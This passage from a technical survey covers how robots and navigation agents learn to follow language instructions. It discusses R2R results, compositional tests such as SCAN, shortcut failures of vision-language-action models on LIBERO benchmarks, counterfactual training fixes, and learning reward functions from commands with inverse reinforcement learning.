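By the end of 2024, agents had nearly caught up with people on this benchmark, largely because of more and better training data. In *Bootstrapping Language-Guided Navigation Learning with Self-Refining Data Flywheel*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained one model to write instructions for unlabelled routes and another to follow them. If the second model followed the original route when given only the instruction, they added the instruction and route to the training data. If not, the first model wrote a new instruction. Three rounds produced about 20 million instructions in 860 environments. The resulting agent succeeded on 86% of routes in the unseen validation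 buildings and 85% in the test buildings, where people score 86%. It also took fewer detours than people.

More data had not been enough without better instructions. Wang and colleagues report that training only on an earlier set of 4.9 million machine-written instructions from 800 buildings gave 63.9% success in unseen buildings, while the 14,000 human-written instructions from 61 buildings gave 65.9%. Their filter favours instructions that the agent can already follow, but people wrote the test instructions.

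In one configuration, *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) reached 80.1% on the unseen validation buildings, below the result from 2024. Much recent work uses a harder version called R2R-CE, in which the agent moves in steps of 0.25 metres and turns of 15 degrees instead of jumping between camera positions. Wang and colleagues' agent reached only 64% on the R2R-CE test buildings. *Efficient-VLN* (2025) reports 73.2% in unseen validation buildings with a single ordinary camera.

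Recent systems again use success signals, now in a second stage of training after imitation. In *Embodied-Navigator* (2026), this stage raised the success rate in unseen buildings from 55.7% to 66.2%. In *ETP-R1* (2025), it added only 2 points, using a reward based on stopping near the goal, succeeding and taking an efficient path. The imitation stage in *ETP-R1* had already used states that the policy reached by itself, which may partly explain the smaller gain.

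The gap between familiar and new buildings has narrowed since 2017 but has not closed. Karim, Tabassum and colleagues (2026) report in *AlphaNav* that one trained copy of a small R2R-CE model succeeded on 62.7% of 300 routes in its training buildings and 53.6% of routes in new ones. In relative terms, its success rate was about 15% lower in new buildings, while the 2017 agent's was 44% lower. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, and because Karim and colleagues also used the 300 familiar routes to choose the model's settings. Much of the remaining difficulty is in deciding where to stop. When the simulator stopped the same agent automatically near the goal, its success rate in new buildings rose to 72.5%.

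### Known words in new combinations

A new building changes the layout, the furniture and the wording of the directions all at once, so a failure there is hard to explain. *Generalization without systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduces SCAN, an artificial test that changes only one thing. The system has to translate commands from a small grammar into action sequences, with no surroundings to look at. For "walk left", it should turn left and then walk.

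In one version of the test, the training set includes "walk", "run" and "look" in many kinds of commands, but "jump" only as a one-word command. The model is then tested on longer commands with "jump". A person who knows what "walk twice" and "jump" mean can easily understand "jump twice".

According to the summary in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), standard recurrent networks were almost perfect when the experimenters split the commands into training and test sets at random. But they did very poorly on the "jump" test and on a test that required longer action sequences than those in training.

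The cloning loss helps to explain the failure on "jump". A model could learn that "jump" is a verb like the others, or that any command containing "jump" calls for a single jump and nothing else. Both rules reproduce every demonstrated action, so the loss is equally low for both. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) gives a similar explanation, that the networks memorised biases present in the training set. A grammar like Artzi and Zettlemoyer's excludes the second rule in advance, because any word in the verb category can combine with "twice".

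Later methods solved part of the problem. The network in the 2019 paper processes word order separately from word meaning, and it did substantially better than other recurrent networks. Convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together, also improved on the early results. However, *Compositionality decomposed* notes that their errors were not systematic, so they had not fully learned any of the rules.

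In *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (2020), Ruis and colleagues added surroundings in a version called gSCAN. The agent stands in a grid of objects and is tested on eight kinds of new combination. Both models that Ruis and colleagues tried failed on most of the tasks, according to *Think before you act* (2020). In *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (2021), Qiu, Hu and colleagues got strong results on most of the tasks with a general-purpose Transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It used attention to connect the words to the picture, and did better than networks designed specially for the problem. Many of the remaining errors involved the structure of the command, regardless of what was in the grid. Qiu and colleagues also found that the models needed a surprising amount of data for such a narrow set of commands.

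### How a vision-language-action model is built

A VLA model usually starts as a vision-language model, a Transformer trained on large collections of text and images to produce text about images. Its builders change the output from text to actions and train the model further on demonstrations.

Karim and colleagues' model fits this description, although it steers a simulated agent rather than a robot arm. It starts from Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model with about 2 billion parameters. At each decision, the network receives the instruction, eight earlier camera frames and the current one as a single sequence. Attention lets the network use every word and every earlier frame when processing each part of the current image, much as Mei and colleagues' aligner let it use the words at each step. New output layers predict the direction of the route, a point in the image to head for, and whether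 to stop. Fixed rules convert these predictions into turns and steps.

For the direction, the network chooses among 24 sectors of 15 degrees each, and the loss is

−Σₖ yₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the predicted probability of sector k and yₖ is the target. If the target puts all its weight on one sector, this is exactly −log π(a | u, s), the behaviour-cloning loss for one step. Karim and colleagues spread the target a little over the neighbouring sectors, so a near miss costs less than a wrong turn. The other outputs have similar terms of their own.

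The policy first learns to imitate reference routes. In a second stage, it chooses its own actions, and the states it reaches are labeled with the way back to the instructed route. This stage raised success in unseen buildings from 43.9% to 49.3% in one copy of the model. Training changes only 75.8 million parameters, about 3% of the total, so most of the original vision-language model is unchanged.

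| | Mei and colleagues | Anderson and colleagues | Karim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Learned from about 2,000 sentences | Learned from about 14,000 instructions | Pretrained, then adjusted |
| State | List of things in view | One photograph, plus a memory of earlier steps | Current frame and eight earlier ones |
| Output | Next action | One of six actions | Direction, target point and stop |
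| Loss | −log of the demonstrated action's probability | The same | The same for direction, plus terms for the other outputs |

A robot arm has to make continuous movements rather than choose among sectors. One solution is to divide each range of movement into small intervals and predict an interval, which leaves the loss unchanged. Another is to predict the movement as a number. If the policy is a bell curve of fixed width centered on that number, −log π is the squared error multiplied by a constant, plus another constant. Some VLA models instead start from random noise and refine it into a movement, so they need a random seed as an input, like the one in Park and colleagues' formula. Their loss still pulls the output towards the demonstrated movement for the given image and instruction, although it is not exactly a log probability.

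The same design can be trained both to control robot arms and to navigate. After joint training on both kinds of data, *Qwen-VLA* (2026) scored 57.5% on R2R-CE in unseen buildings.

### What pretraining adds

Mei and colleagues' network couldn't interpret a word that was missing from its training sentences. A vision-language model has been trained on the word "futon" and pictures of futons before its first navigation example, so it may be able to follow "wait by the futon" even if no demonstration includes a futon. However, robot models often fail to use such knowledge when the instruction or the scene changes. The progress since 2017 doesn't show how much pretraining contributes, because the amount of navigation data, network size and training methods also changed.

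Pretraining does not supply the user's reasons. The first bookings of the thrifty and the loyal traveller are identical as demonstrations, so the cloning loss is the same for both, and training produces the same policy. A success signal doesn't distinguish them either, since both travellers were satisfied. A pretrained model might predict what people who ask for JetBlue usually care about, but it would make the same prediction for both. A policy could learn to treat them differently only from bookings at other prices, and only if its input also identified the traveller.

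## When an instruction only recalls a memorised behaviour

A VLA model can complete more than 90% of the tasks in a standard test and still fail when two objects on the table change places. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, trace this failure to the training demonstrations. In a typical set, each instruction goes with one task, which the robot performs with much the same movement every time. Behaviour cloning can then produce a policy that uses the instruction as a label for a memorised movement, regardless of what the words refer to in the scene.

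### Two policies that fit the same demonstrations

Suppose a robot learns "put the bowl on the plate" from 50 demonstrations. In all of them the bowl is on the left and the plate is on the right, so the arm reaches left, closes its gripper and moves right. A *grounded* policy finds the bowl and the plate in the image and moves the bowl to the plate. A *lookup* policy finds the training sentence most similar to its instruction and repeats the movement paired with that sentence. Both policies reproduce all 50 demonstrations, so they have the same cloning loss.

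Now somebody swaps the bowl and the plate. The grounded policy reaches right and succeeds, while the lookup policy reaches left and picks up the plate. Chen and colleagues write the two policies as

π_ground(a | u, s) = π(a | g(s, r(u)))

π_lookup(a | u, s) = π(a | k(u))

where r(u) is what the words refer to, g locates it in the scene s, and k(u) is the nearest training instruction. The scene doesn't appear on the right-hand side of the second formula. This is an idealisation, because a real policy also uses its cameras to adjust the movement as it goes. Chen and colleagues use the name *instruction-action binding* for the realistic version, in which the instruction selects a familiar movement and vision only corrects the details.

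They state the condition for this as H(T | u) ≈ 0. This conditional entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain the task T remains once the instruction u is known. It is 2 bits if a sentence could equally well belong to any of four tasks, and zero if the sentence always belongs to the same task. A clear instruction should identify its task, so zero entropy is harmless by itself, but it becomes a problem when the demonstrations all show nearly the same movement.

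The scene can act as a label in the same way. LIBERO, a widely used benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks, has four groups of ten tasks, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on LIBERO with the instructions hidden. It succeeded on 90.2% of Spatial attempts (97.8% for the same kind of model with instructions), 99.6% of Object attempts (98.8%) and 86.0% of Long attempts (92.0%). In Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene, it succeeded on 9.8%, about the rate expected from guessing among ten tasks, while the model with instructions succeeded on 97.4%. On 24 tasks from another benchmark, RoboCasa, the model scored 44.6% without instructions and 47.8% with them.

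A policy can therefore do well on three of the LIBERO groups without any language. In the fourth, Goal, it needs the instruction, but only to tell ten tasks apart. None of the four groups requires it to combine the instruction with the objects' positions.

### Whether the right action changes

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extends LIBERO with altered versions of its tasks. Chen and colleagues divide these alterations into two kinds. *Nuisance* changes, such as a reworded sentence or a bowl in another colour, leave the demonstrated action correct, while *counterfactual* changes, such as swapped positions or a new target, require a different action. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts for two VLA models, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7, averaged over the four groups.

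| Change to the task | Is the demonstrated action still right? | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 96 | 93 |
| Reworded instruction | Yes | 96 | 92 |
| New object appearance | Usually | 87 | 77 |
| Swapped positions | No | 27 | 1 |
| New task | No | 26 | 20 |

π0.5 is very robust when the old movement still works, but mostly fails when it doesn't. Averaging the four altered rows would hide this difference, because the resulting robustness score of 59% would suggest a moderately robust policy.

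However, rewording an instruction can sometimes lower the success rate. In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yin and Zhang (2026) used a larger set of paraphrases that replace the verbs and object names in the Goal tasks. The success rate fell from 93.0% to 73.6% for π0.5 and from 72.0% to 4.5% for SmolVLA, a small model. Even so, π0.5's movement for a paraphrase was closer to its movement for the correct task than for any other task in 94% of cases. The same was true in 52% of cases for SmolVLA, far above the 10% expected by chance.

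Yin and Zhang conclude that the models still encode which task was requested, but that the part generating the movements uses this information incorrectly. In a third model, VLA-Adapter, they took the internal features computed from a paraphrase and replaced them with those from the original wording just before the last stage of action generation, and success rose from 60% to 96%.

### What the robot does when it fails

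Chen and colleagues ran 381 trials of π0.5 with an altered instruction or scene to find out what a robot does when it fails to do the requested task. An annotator compared each video with the original behaviour, the newly required behaviour and the other tasks in the training data.

The robot repeated the original task in 52% of attempts, performed a different task from training in 15%, and combined parts of familiar tasks in 1%. These add up to 69% before rounding. It followed or nearly followed the new requirement in 27% of attempts, and in the remaining 4% its movement became unrecognisable. A second annotator labelled 117 of the videos and agreed with the first on whether the behaviour was familiar in 91% of them.

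The shares depend on which alterations the researchers chose. In 90 of the attempts, the alteration was mild enough that the familiar behaviour was still correct. Excluding those attempts, the familiar behaviour accounts for 87% of the rest. GR00T-N1.7 gave a similar result on the same 381 cases, repeating the familiar behaviour in 73% and following the instruction in 14%, but it collapsed more often.

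When the instruction in a Spatial task named a new destination, the robot followed the path to the old one in all 30 attempts. It performed another training task in 21 of 30 attempts when several parts of a Goal instruction changed at once.

The Object tasks separate choosing an object from tracking it. When the researchers swapped the named object with another and kept the instruction the same, the robot usually reached for whatever was now in the named object's old place (25 of 30 attempts). When they only moved the named object by 10 cm, the robot usually followed it (also 25 of 30). When they combined the changes, putting the wrong object in the old place and shifting it by 10 cm, the robot reached for the wrong object in all nine attempts and tracked it accurately to its shifted position. The robot's vision was good enough to guide the gripper, but the robot hadn't used it to check which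 object the instruction named.

### Replacing the internal state

Labels on videos cannot establish what produced the behaviour, so Chen and colleagues also examined the models' internal states. The part of π0.5 that generates movements takes as input a set of numbers computed from the camera images and the instruction. For 45 Goal attempts that ended in the wrong training task, the researchers compared these numbers with those that each of the ten training instructions produced for the same image. In 34 cases, the nearest match was the instruction for the task the robot performed. Comparing only the wording of the instructions identified that task in 22 cases. The internal state therefore contains information about which familiar task the robot will perform, beyond the overlap in words.

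While the robot worked on one Object task, they then replaced its internal state at every step with the state from the start of another task, leaving the real scene and instruction unchanged. The arm ended nearer to the other task's object in 109 of 200 attempts, compared with none of 200 control attempts. The robot completed the original task in every control attempt and in none of the altered ones. The same experiment on GR00T-N1.7 redirected the arm in 121 of 200 attempts.

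The robot didn't complete the substituted task either, which is unsurprising because the replacement numbers came from a single frozen image of a different scene. Those numbers also mixed visual information with language, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the words. A smaller test on the 45 Goal cases kept the image fixed and, during one prediction, replaced the state with the one for a different instruction. The resulting change in movement was closer in direction to demonstrations of the substituted task than to those of other tasks, with average cosine similarities of 0.44 and 0.18 respectively (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones).

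### Is language ignored, or used as a key?

Zhou and colleagues had interpreted similar failures differently. When they replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "fdsgfdsgsd", the robot made nearly the same movement. When they put alphabet soup where the salad dressing had been, it grasped the soup, and when they removed the bottle, it closed its gripper on empty air. They concluded that the instruction has little influence on the model's decision and that the model recalls a memorised movement from the look of the scene.

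These demonstrations have no success counts, and the two grasping tests fit either explanation. A policy would reach for the bottle's old position whether it recalled a memorised motion from the sentence or from the scene.

The nonsense instruction is better evidence that the model ignored language, but only for tasks like the salad dressing one. That task belongs to the Object group, in which Lian and colleagues' model scored 99.6% without receiving any instructions. If the scene already identifies the task, training does little to make the model depend on the instruction.

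The Goal tasks are a fairer test because they share a scene, and the instruction clearly matters there. When Yin and Zhang gave their modified π0.5 instructions for the wrong task, its success rate fell from 75.6% to 2.9%. A policy that ignored language would have scored the same with either instruction. These results suggest that a model relies on whichever cue identified the task in training, which is the scene when each scene has one task and the instruction when several tasks share a scene.

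An error in the LIBERO-PRO software also affects the dispute. Its evaluation program read the instruction from the task file's name, but the altered instruction was inside the file. In the tests with reworded instructions and new tasks, the policy therefore received the original instruction while the simulator checked for success at the altered task. Even a policy that followed instructions perfectly would have failed the new tasks, and the rewording test never gave the policy a reworded instruction. The maintainers have acknowledged the error, and Chen and colleagues corrected it for all their results.

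Scores from the uncorrected program on these two tests are not evidence of how the policy responds to language. The error does not affect the tests with swapped positions or altered objects, which keep the original instruction. The nonsense strings may have gone through the same program, in which case the policy never received them and would have behaved as before, but the error is only known to affect the two scored tests.

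Even after the correction, when π0.5 received the right sentence, it succeeded in only 11% of attempts on new tasks in the Object group. A simple script that read the same sentence, and had the exact object positions, completed 90 of 100.

### Scenes with many possible tasks

One possible fix is to train in scenes where the image doesn't reveal the task. *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of this kind, with 75 training tasks spread over only six scene set-ups. The entropy of the task given the scene is 3.78 bits, about the same as for a choice among 14 equally likely tasks. For LIBERO it is 0.88 bits, less than for a choice between two equally likely tasks.

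The benchmark tests each policy at four levels. L0 repeats the training conditions. L1 keeps the instruction but swaps the objects' positions. L2 keeps the layout but recombines familiar words into new instructions, and L3 changes both layout and instruction. Guo and colleagues also score *intent*, whether the robot goes for the right object or place, separately from whether it manages the grasp. The table gives average intent scores for π0.5 over the benchmark's four task families, which cover spatial relations, object properties, paths and simple logic.

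| Level | Normal instructions | Empty instructions |
|---|---|---|
| L0, as in training | 92 | 15 |
| L1, objects exchanged | 56 | 8 |
| L2, words recombined | 39 | 14 |
| L3, both | 36 | 12 |

At L0 the model depends heavily on the instruction, as the difference between 92 and 15 shows. But its intent score falls steeply at the other levels, so clumsy grasping cannot explain the failures. An older model, π0, fell from 98.2 to 0.0 on the spatial tasks when the objects changed places, as would a model that only looked up a memorised behaviour for each instruction.

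When a scene allows many tasks, a policy can't identify the task from the image alone, but it can still memorise a behaviour for each sentence. If each sentence appears with only one task and one arrangement of objects, H(T | u) is still near zero, and a lookup on the sentence fits all the demonstrations. More demonstrations of the same kind do not change this. On the object-property tasks, Guo and colleagues doubled the number of demonstrations per task from 25 to 50. All the intent scores rose a little, but the gap between L0 and L2 stayed at about 55 points.

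A stronger vision-language model didn't help either. Of 20 questions about the objects in one scene, the vision-language part of π0.5 answered three correctly after robot training, while Qwen3-VL, a newer model, answered 19. But a robot policy built on Qwen3-VL still had an intent score of only 6 on the object-property tasks when the objects changed places.

### Instructions about how to move

If an instruction works mainly as a label for a whole task, adding words about how to do the task should help little. Park and colleagues, who distinguish what to do from how to do it, tested this on five VLA models. They collected failed attempts and had a separate vision-language model watch each video and write a one- or two-sentence correction. Then they reran each attempt from the same starting point with the correction added to the instruction.

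For the three general-purpose models, the correction rescued 12.8% of 390 failures. A reversed correction, with the opposite directions and timing, rescued 11.8%. Retrying with a new random seed and no correction rescued 28.2%. The corrected attempts kept the old seed, so part of the advantage of retrying comes from fresh randomness. The seed doesn't affect the comparison between the correction and its reverse, which shows that the content of the advice made almost no difference. Park and colleagues checked 50 of the corrections by hand and found that 44 matched the failure, so bad advice can explain only part of the result.

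They suspect the training data is the cause, because a demonstration usually has one instruction for its whole length, although the arm approaches, grasps and carries in turn. To test this, they retrained the models on the same demonstrations with a sentence added for each segment to describe how the arm moves. After retraining, the arm moved further in the stated direction when given a correction than when given the opposite correction in about 84% of episodes. For models trained for the same time on the original instructions, the figure was about 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

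This responsiveness was narrow. Park and colleagues built three tasks in which a condition for success appears only in the instruction. In one, an invisible barrier blocks one side of a carrot and the instruction names the open side. The robots, including those running the retrained models, sometimes picked up the carrot, but they went over the barrier in every successful attempt. In the other two tasks, the instruction named the end of the carrot to grasp or the half of a towel to place a spoon on, and the retrained models did no better than chance. Most of the added training sentences described directions of motion, and few mentioned a part of an object.

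### An instruction that loses to a habit

*World action models* are robot policies that predict both the robot's actions and how the scene will change, often as video. In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested one called OpenWAM on a benchmark whose instructions conflict with the behaviour the model learned for each scene. It succeeded in only 5.1% of attempts, usually reaching for the object it had learned to reach for in that scene. Yet its internal representation contained information about the object named in the instruction.

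Ji and colleagues propose that two signals compete: P, which is attached to the habitual object, and I, which is attached to the object named in the instruction. Suppose object B is the habitual choice in a scene and A is the alternative. The model represents the image as patches, and v_A and v_B stand for the appearance of the two objects.

| Instruction names | Patches of A | Patches of B |
|---|---|---|
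| A | v_A + I | v_B + P |
| B | v_A | v_B + P + I |

If P is stronger than I, the robot takes B whichever instruction it gets. Subtracting B's patches from A's gives v_A − v_B − P + I under the first instruction and v_A − v_B − P − I under the second. Half the difference between these two results is I, because the other terms cancel.

Ji and colleagues then strengthened I in the running model without retraining it. Success on tasks that involve picking up an object rose from 3.8% to 53.0%. When they instead moved P to the named object, success rose to 50.8%. The model therefore had information about the instruction that could steer the robot, but the information was normally too weak to do so.

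This seems to be the shortcut through the scene rather than the one through the sentence. Ji and colleagues propose a fix that is consistent with this reading. They show the model the same recorded image with several different instructions and train it to mark the object each instruction names. The marking component can be removed after training, and the method needs no new demonstrations. With this training, OpenWAM's success rate rose from 5.1% to 65.1%.

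### The same words with different actions

Lian and colleagues also designed their repair to break the shortcut through the scene. They add a term to the training objective that rewards a high value of

log π(a | u, s) − log p(a | s)

where p(a | s) is the probability of the action for a policy that sees only the scene. The term is large when the instruction makes the action much more likely than the scene alone would. On a simulated benchmark called SimplerEnv, average success rose from 55.2% to 66.5%.

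The method did not fix the failures in the other tests. On RoboFollow's object-property tasks, a model trained this way had an intent score of 65 at L0, 6 at L1 and 0 at L3. It also showed no clear benefit from corrections in Park and colleagues' experiment on five models. A likely reason is that a model can also satisfy the added term by memorising a movement for each sentence. The instruction then has a large effect on the action even when the movement is wrong for the scene.

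Preventing a policy from choosing actions from the sentence alone requires the opposite kind of example, in which the same instruction calls for different actions in two visibly different scenes. If the earlier example also included a scene with the bowl on the right and the plate on the left, "put the bowl on the plate" would go with two movements. A policy that repeated only one of them would get the other demonstrations wrong, so it would have to use the scene to fit both.

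Chen and colleagues call their version *Equivariant Counterfactual Training*. For LIBERO, they mirror the layout of a scene and the path of the gripper, replay the new path in the simulator and keep the attempts that succeed. They also put both members of a pair into the same training update and add their losses. Success with swapped positions was 59%, compared with 36% for a π0.5 trained for the same number of steps on the original data, and success on new tasks was 28%, compared with 21%. They kept the language part of both models fixed during training, so the 36% is not comparable with the 27% in the earlier table. The new data alone brought the swap score to 56%, so the pairing added only about 3 points.

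Training on all of the original LIBERO demonstrations instead of a quarter of them did not solve the problem. Every score on swapped positions and new tasks remained at least 34 points below the score on unaltered tasks. Adding a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded success on the training tasks did not help either, and changed the standard model's scores on these tests by less than 4 points.

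The clearest result comes from a real robot arm that had to pick up one of four objects and put it in a box. Each model was trained on 400 demonstrations. The standard model had 100 per object, all in one layout, while the others had 25 per object in each of four layouts. When the objects and the box were in positions not used in any layout, the standard model succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts. Varied layouts raised this to 30, and pairing the demonstrations raised it to 35. In the original layout, successes fell slightly, from 40 of 40 to 37.

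For object positions, then, the fix is largely to move objects between demonstrations. Pairing may matter more when the data are already varied. In the CALVIN benchmark, the original demonstrations include the same instructions in differently arranged scenes. Pairing these demonstrations raised the share of attempts in which the robot completed five tasks in a row from 58% to 76%, although Chen and colleagues trained only one copy of each model.

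The repair helps only with distinctions that appear in the new data. When a Spatial instruction named a new destination, the original π0.5 completed the old placement in 29 of 30 attempts, and the repaired version did so in 3 of 30. When the instruction named a new object, both versions still picked up the bowl. Every Spatial instruction in training mentions the same black bowl, so the model could not learn from them that the object word matters. In every group, the repaired model still succeeded much less often on swapped positions and new tasks than on the unaltered tasks.

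### Why mirroring front to back failed

In their first attempt at the Object tasks, Chen and colleagues mirrored each scene from front to back, so that an object near the robot moved to the far side of the table, and trained the robot on pairs of original and mirrored scenes. Its success rate on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

The mirrored scenes required different actions, but the most prominent objects stayed in similar regions of the camera image. In effect, the model received the same sentence and nearly the same picture with two different correct movements. No policy can fit such data well, because the input doesn't indicate which movement to make. The best a policy can do is divide its probability between the two, and a robot that chooses again several times during one attempt may begin one movement and switch to the other.

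Mirroring from left to right moved the objects to clearly different parts of the image, and success on the unaltered tasks stayed at 93%. Front-to-back mirroring also worked, with 97% success, once the researchers shifted the objects. In a useful pair, therefore, the sentence alone must not be enough to identify the right action, but the sentence and scene together must be.

Even with a visible difference, success with swapped positions stayed below 8% in these trials, which used only the Object group. The full method reached 71% on that group, but its models were trained on all four groups with a different procedure.

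### Why a repaired policy still has no preference

A flight-booking agent trained on such pairs would be better at following "I'd like the JetBlue flight", because it would find that flight wherever it appeared in the list instead of choosing the third row because that row was right in training. But its policy is still π(a | u, s). The pairs teach it to work out what a sentence refers to in a new scene, which doesn't help in the second week, when the traveller hasn't given it a sentence.

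Adding those later choices to the training data would not be enough. If the agent's input contains only the earlier exchange and the new list of flights, the thrifty and the loyal traveller look the same but require different actions, like the scenes mirrored from front to back. Adding the traveller's name to the input would distinguish them, but a name contains no information about how much extra that person would pay to fly JetBlue.

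## Learning the goal of a command instead of the actions

To follow "go to the fruit bowl", a policy must identify the object the speaker wants it to reach and find a way there through a house it may never have seen. Fu and colleagues propose to separate these two tasks. A learned model translates the command into a reward function, such as their fruit-bowl detector. A planner, which is a program that searches for the actions with the highest total reward, then finds the route in each house.

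The model learns a reward function r(s, a, u), the reward for taking action a in state s when the command is u, instead of a policy π(a | u, s). The planner then uses this reward to compute a policy for each new house. A programmer could write the reward for one command by hand, but writing one for every possible command would amount to writing an interpreter for the whole language. Most work on this idea therefore tries to learn the reward from examples.

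### Working backwards from behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds good behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) goes the other way: it starts with behaviour, assumes that it was good, and infers the reward function that would make it so. In the maximum-entropy version that Fu and colleagues use, the probability of a trajectory τ grows exponentially with its total reward r(τ):

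p(τ) ∝ exp(r(τ))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose a house has three routes to the fruit bowl, with total rewards of 3, 2 and 1. Dividing the exponential of each reward by the sum of all three exponentials gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The best route is the most likely, but a demonstrator may sometimes take another, so one detour in the data doesn't have to mean that the detour was better. This formula comes from the term favouring randomness that Fu and colleagues add to their decision process.

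Training adjusts the parameters θ of the reward function to make the demonstrated trajectories as probable as possible. The direction of each adjustment is

Σ (ρ_D(s, a) − ρ_θ(s, a)) ∇r_θ(s, a)

summed over all states and actions. Here ρ_D(s, a) is how often the demonstrators take action a in state s, and ρ_θ(s, a) is how often the best policy for the current reward does. The update raises the reward wherever the demonstrators go more often than that policy, and lowers it wherever they go less often.

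For example, suppose the demonstrators always end at the fruit bowl, while the best policy for the current reward ends there in 40% of runs and at the sofa in 50%. The differences are 0.6 for the bowl and −0.5 for the sofa, so the reward for stopping at the bowl rises and the reward for stopping at the sofa falls. Once the policy also always ends at the bowl, the differences are zero and the reward stops changing.

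Many reward functions fit any one demonstration, but requiring the same function to fit demonstrations from different houses rules some of them out. If the bowl is in the kitchen in one house and in the dining room in another, a reward for reaching the kitchen can explain only the first demonstration.

The method is expensive because ρ_θ depends on the current reward, so the program has to solve the planning problem again for every update.

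### Goals that do not name a particular object

An early version of the idea appears in *Learning to Interpret Natural Language Instructions* (Babeş-Vroman, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2012). Its test world is a grid of coloured rooms containing toys that the agent can push around. A reward for "push the star to the green room" could be 1 when toy number 1 is in room number 1 and −1 otherwise, but this is meaningless in a building with other toys and rooms. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues therefore replace the particular objects with properties. The reward is 1 if

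some toy t and some room r satisfy P₁(t) ∧ P₂(r) ∧ toyIn(t, r)

and −1 otherwise. Setting P₁ to "is a star" and P₂ to "is green" gives the reward for this command, and it applies in any building that has toys and rooms.

In this design, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) helps find which conditions matter, because a person who pushes the star into the green room also touches the star and ends up in the room. In a worked example, IRL gives a weight of 1.91 to the star being in the room, 1.12 to touching the star and 0.80 to the agent being in the room. A separate module then builds the general task from the conditions with the highest weights.

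Babeş-Vroman and colleagues had not yet built the whole system. They tested a simplified version, trained on six sentences for two tasks: taking the star to the green room and going there without it. This version ignores grammar. It estimates how likely each word is under each reward function and multiplies the results for all the words in a sentence. For the new command "Go to green room", the product was about 480 times higher for going alone, and the agent carried out the command correctly. For "Go with the star to green", the product was 25 times higher for going alone because "go" outweighed the other words. The agent therefore left the star behind. Even a perfect planner can't correct such a mistake, because it is given the wrong goal.

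*Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions* (MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues, 2015) presents a system that learned from commands paired with demonstrations and then carried out commands in new surroundings. The learned model was also transferred to a robot with a different set of actions. A policy would have to be retrained for the second robot because its outputs are the first robot's actions, whereas a reward function that tests whether the star is in the green room is the same for both.

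Learning the goal suits commands that state an outcome. A command such as "Take three steps north" already specifies the actions, so it leaves a planner almost nothing to plan. *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs* uses one system with separate branches for commands about goals and commands about actions, assuming that each command belongs entirely to one type.

### A classifier for finished tasks

These early systems relied on hand-written predicates such as toyIn. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, trained a neural network to recognise from an image whether a task was finished. Their agent moves coloured blocks around a grid to satisfy instructions such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. There are 990 possible instructions, all written in a small formal language.

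The network D(u, s) estimates the probability that state s satisfies instruction u, and the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever that probability exceeds 0.5. The positive training examples are images of correctly finished tasks, with no record of the actions that completed them. The negative examples are states that the agent reaches while it learns.

This causes a problem as the agent improves, because more of the "negative" states are in fact correct. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore discard the 75% of the agent's states that the network rates highest and use only the rest as negatives. With this correction, the agent succeeded in 99.5% of episodes. When the researchers held 10% of the instructions out of training, it did equally well on them. However, the agent reached only 60% success with 8,000 examples of finished states, and its best performance required more than 100,000.

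The researchers then made red squares immovable. The agent could still carry out almost all the instructions. For instance, it could put a red square above a blue circle by moving the circle. On instructions that mention a red square, success fell from 98% to 52%. The researchers then froze the classifier and let the agent practise in the altered world with the classifier's reward, and success rose to 69.3%.

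The reward therefore remained useful after the old actions stopped working, although the agent recovered only 17 of the 46 points it had lost. Errors in the classifier or incomplete relearning could explain the rest. This was also an easy test for the classifier, because the altered world looks the same as the original.

In a harder test, the agent had to arrange blocks into shapes such as an L, which it could place anywhere and in any orientation. The 36 instructions allow about 390 million correct arrangements, and the classifier was trained on 100,000 of them. People judged 58% of 200 attempts correct by eye. The agent succeeded 92% of the time with four blocks on the grid, but only 24% with four more of another colour in the way.

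### Rewards learned in 76 houses

Fu and colleagues tested the idea in surroundings that vary, using a dataset of 1,413 tasks in 76 simulated house layouts. The agent has to go to an object or room in 697 of the tasks and move an object to another place in the other 716. A fixed grammar generates the commands, which all have the form "go to X" or "move X to Y".

The experiment used 1,004 tasks for training and two other groups for testing. The first group has 236 tasks in the training houses, with new combinations of familiar objects and places. The second has 173 tasks in houses that were not used in training.

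The agent moves over a grid by stepping forward or turning, and has one more action for picking up or dropping an object. At each position it receives four small images, one for each compass direction. The simulator labels every pixel with the type of object it belongs to, so the network doesn't have to learn what a cup looks like in a photograph.

One part of the reward network turns the command into a list of 32 numbers, and another turns the images into a list of the same length. The network multiplies the two lists element by element and computes a single reward from the result, so the command can determine which objects in the images count. Neither part takes the agent's coordinates or a map as input, so the same network can score a position in any house.

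For each task, Fu and colleagues generated ten demonstrations from an optimal policy. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a task, its command and its demonstrations.
2. Use the current reward and a complete map of the house to compute the best policy exactly.
3. Compute how often this policy visits each state and takes each action.
4. Change the reward network according to the difference between these frequencies and the demonstrators'.

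For comparison, they trained a policy by behaviour cloning with almost the same network. This policy learned to match the probabilities that an optimal policy gives to each action, which provide more information than a few demonstrations. They also tested *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), which trains a network to tell demonstrated behaviour from the learner's and uses its output as the reward. They also fitted a network directly to the true rewards to see how well a learned reward could do under ideal conditions.

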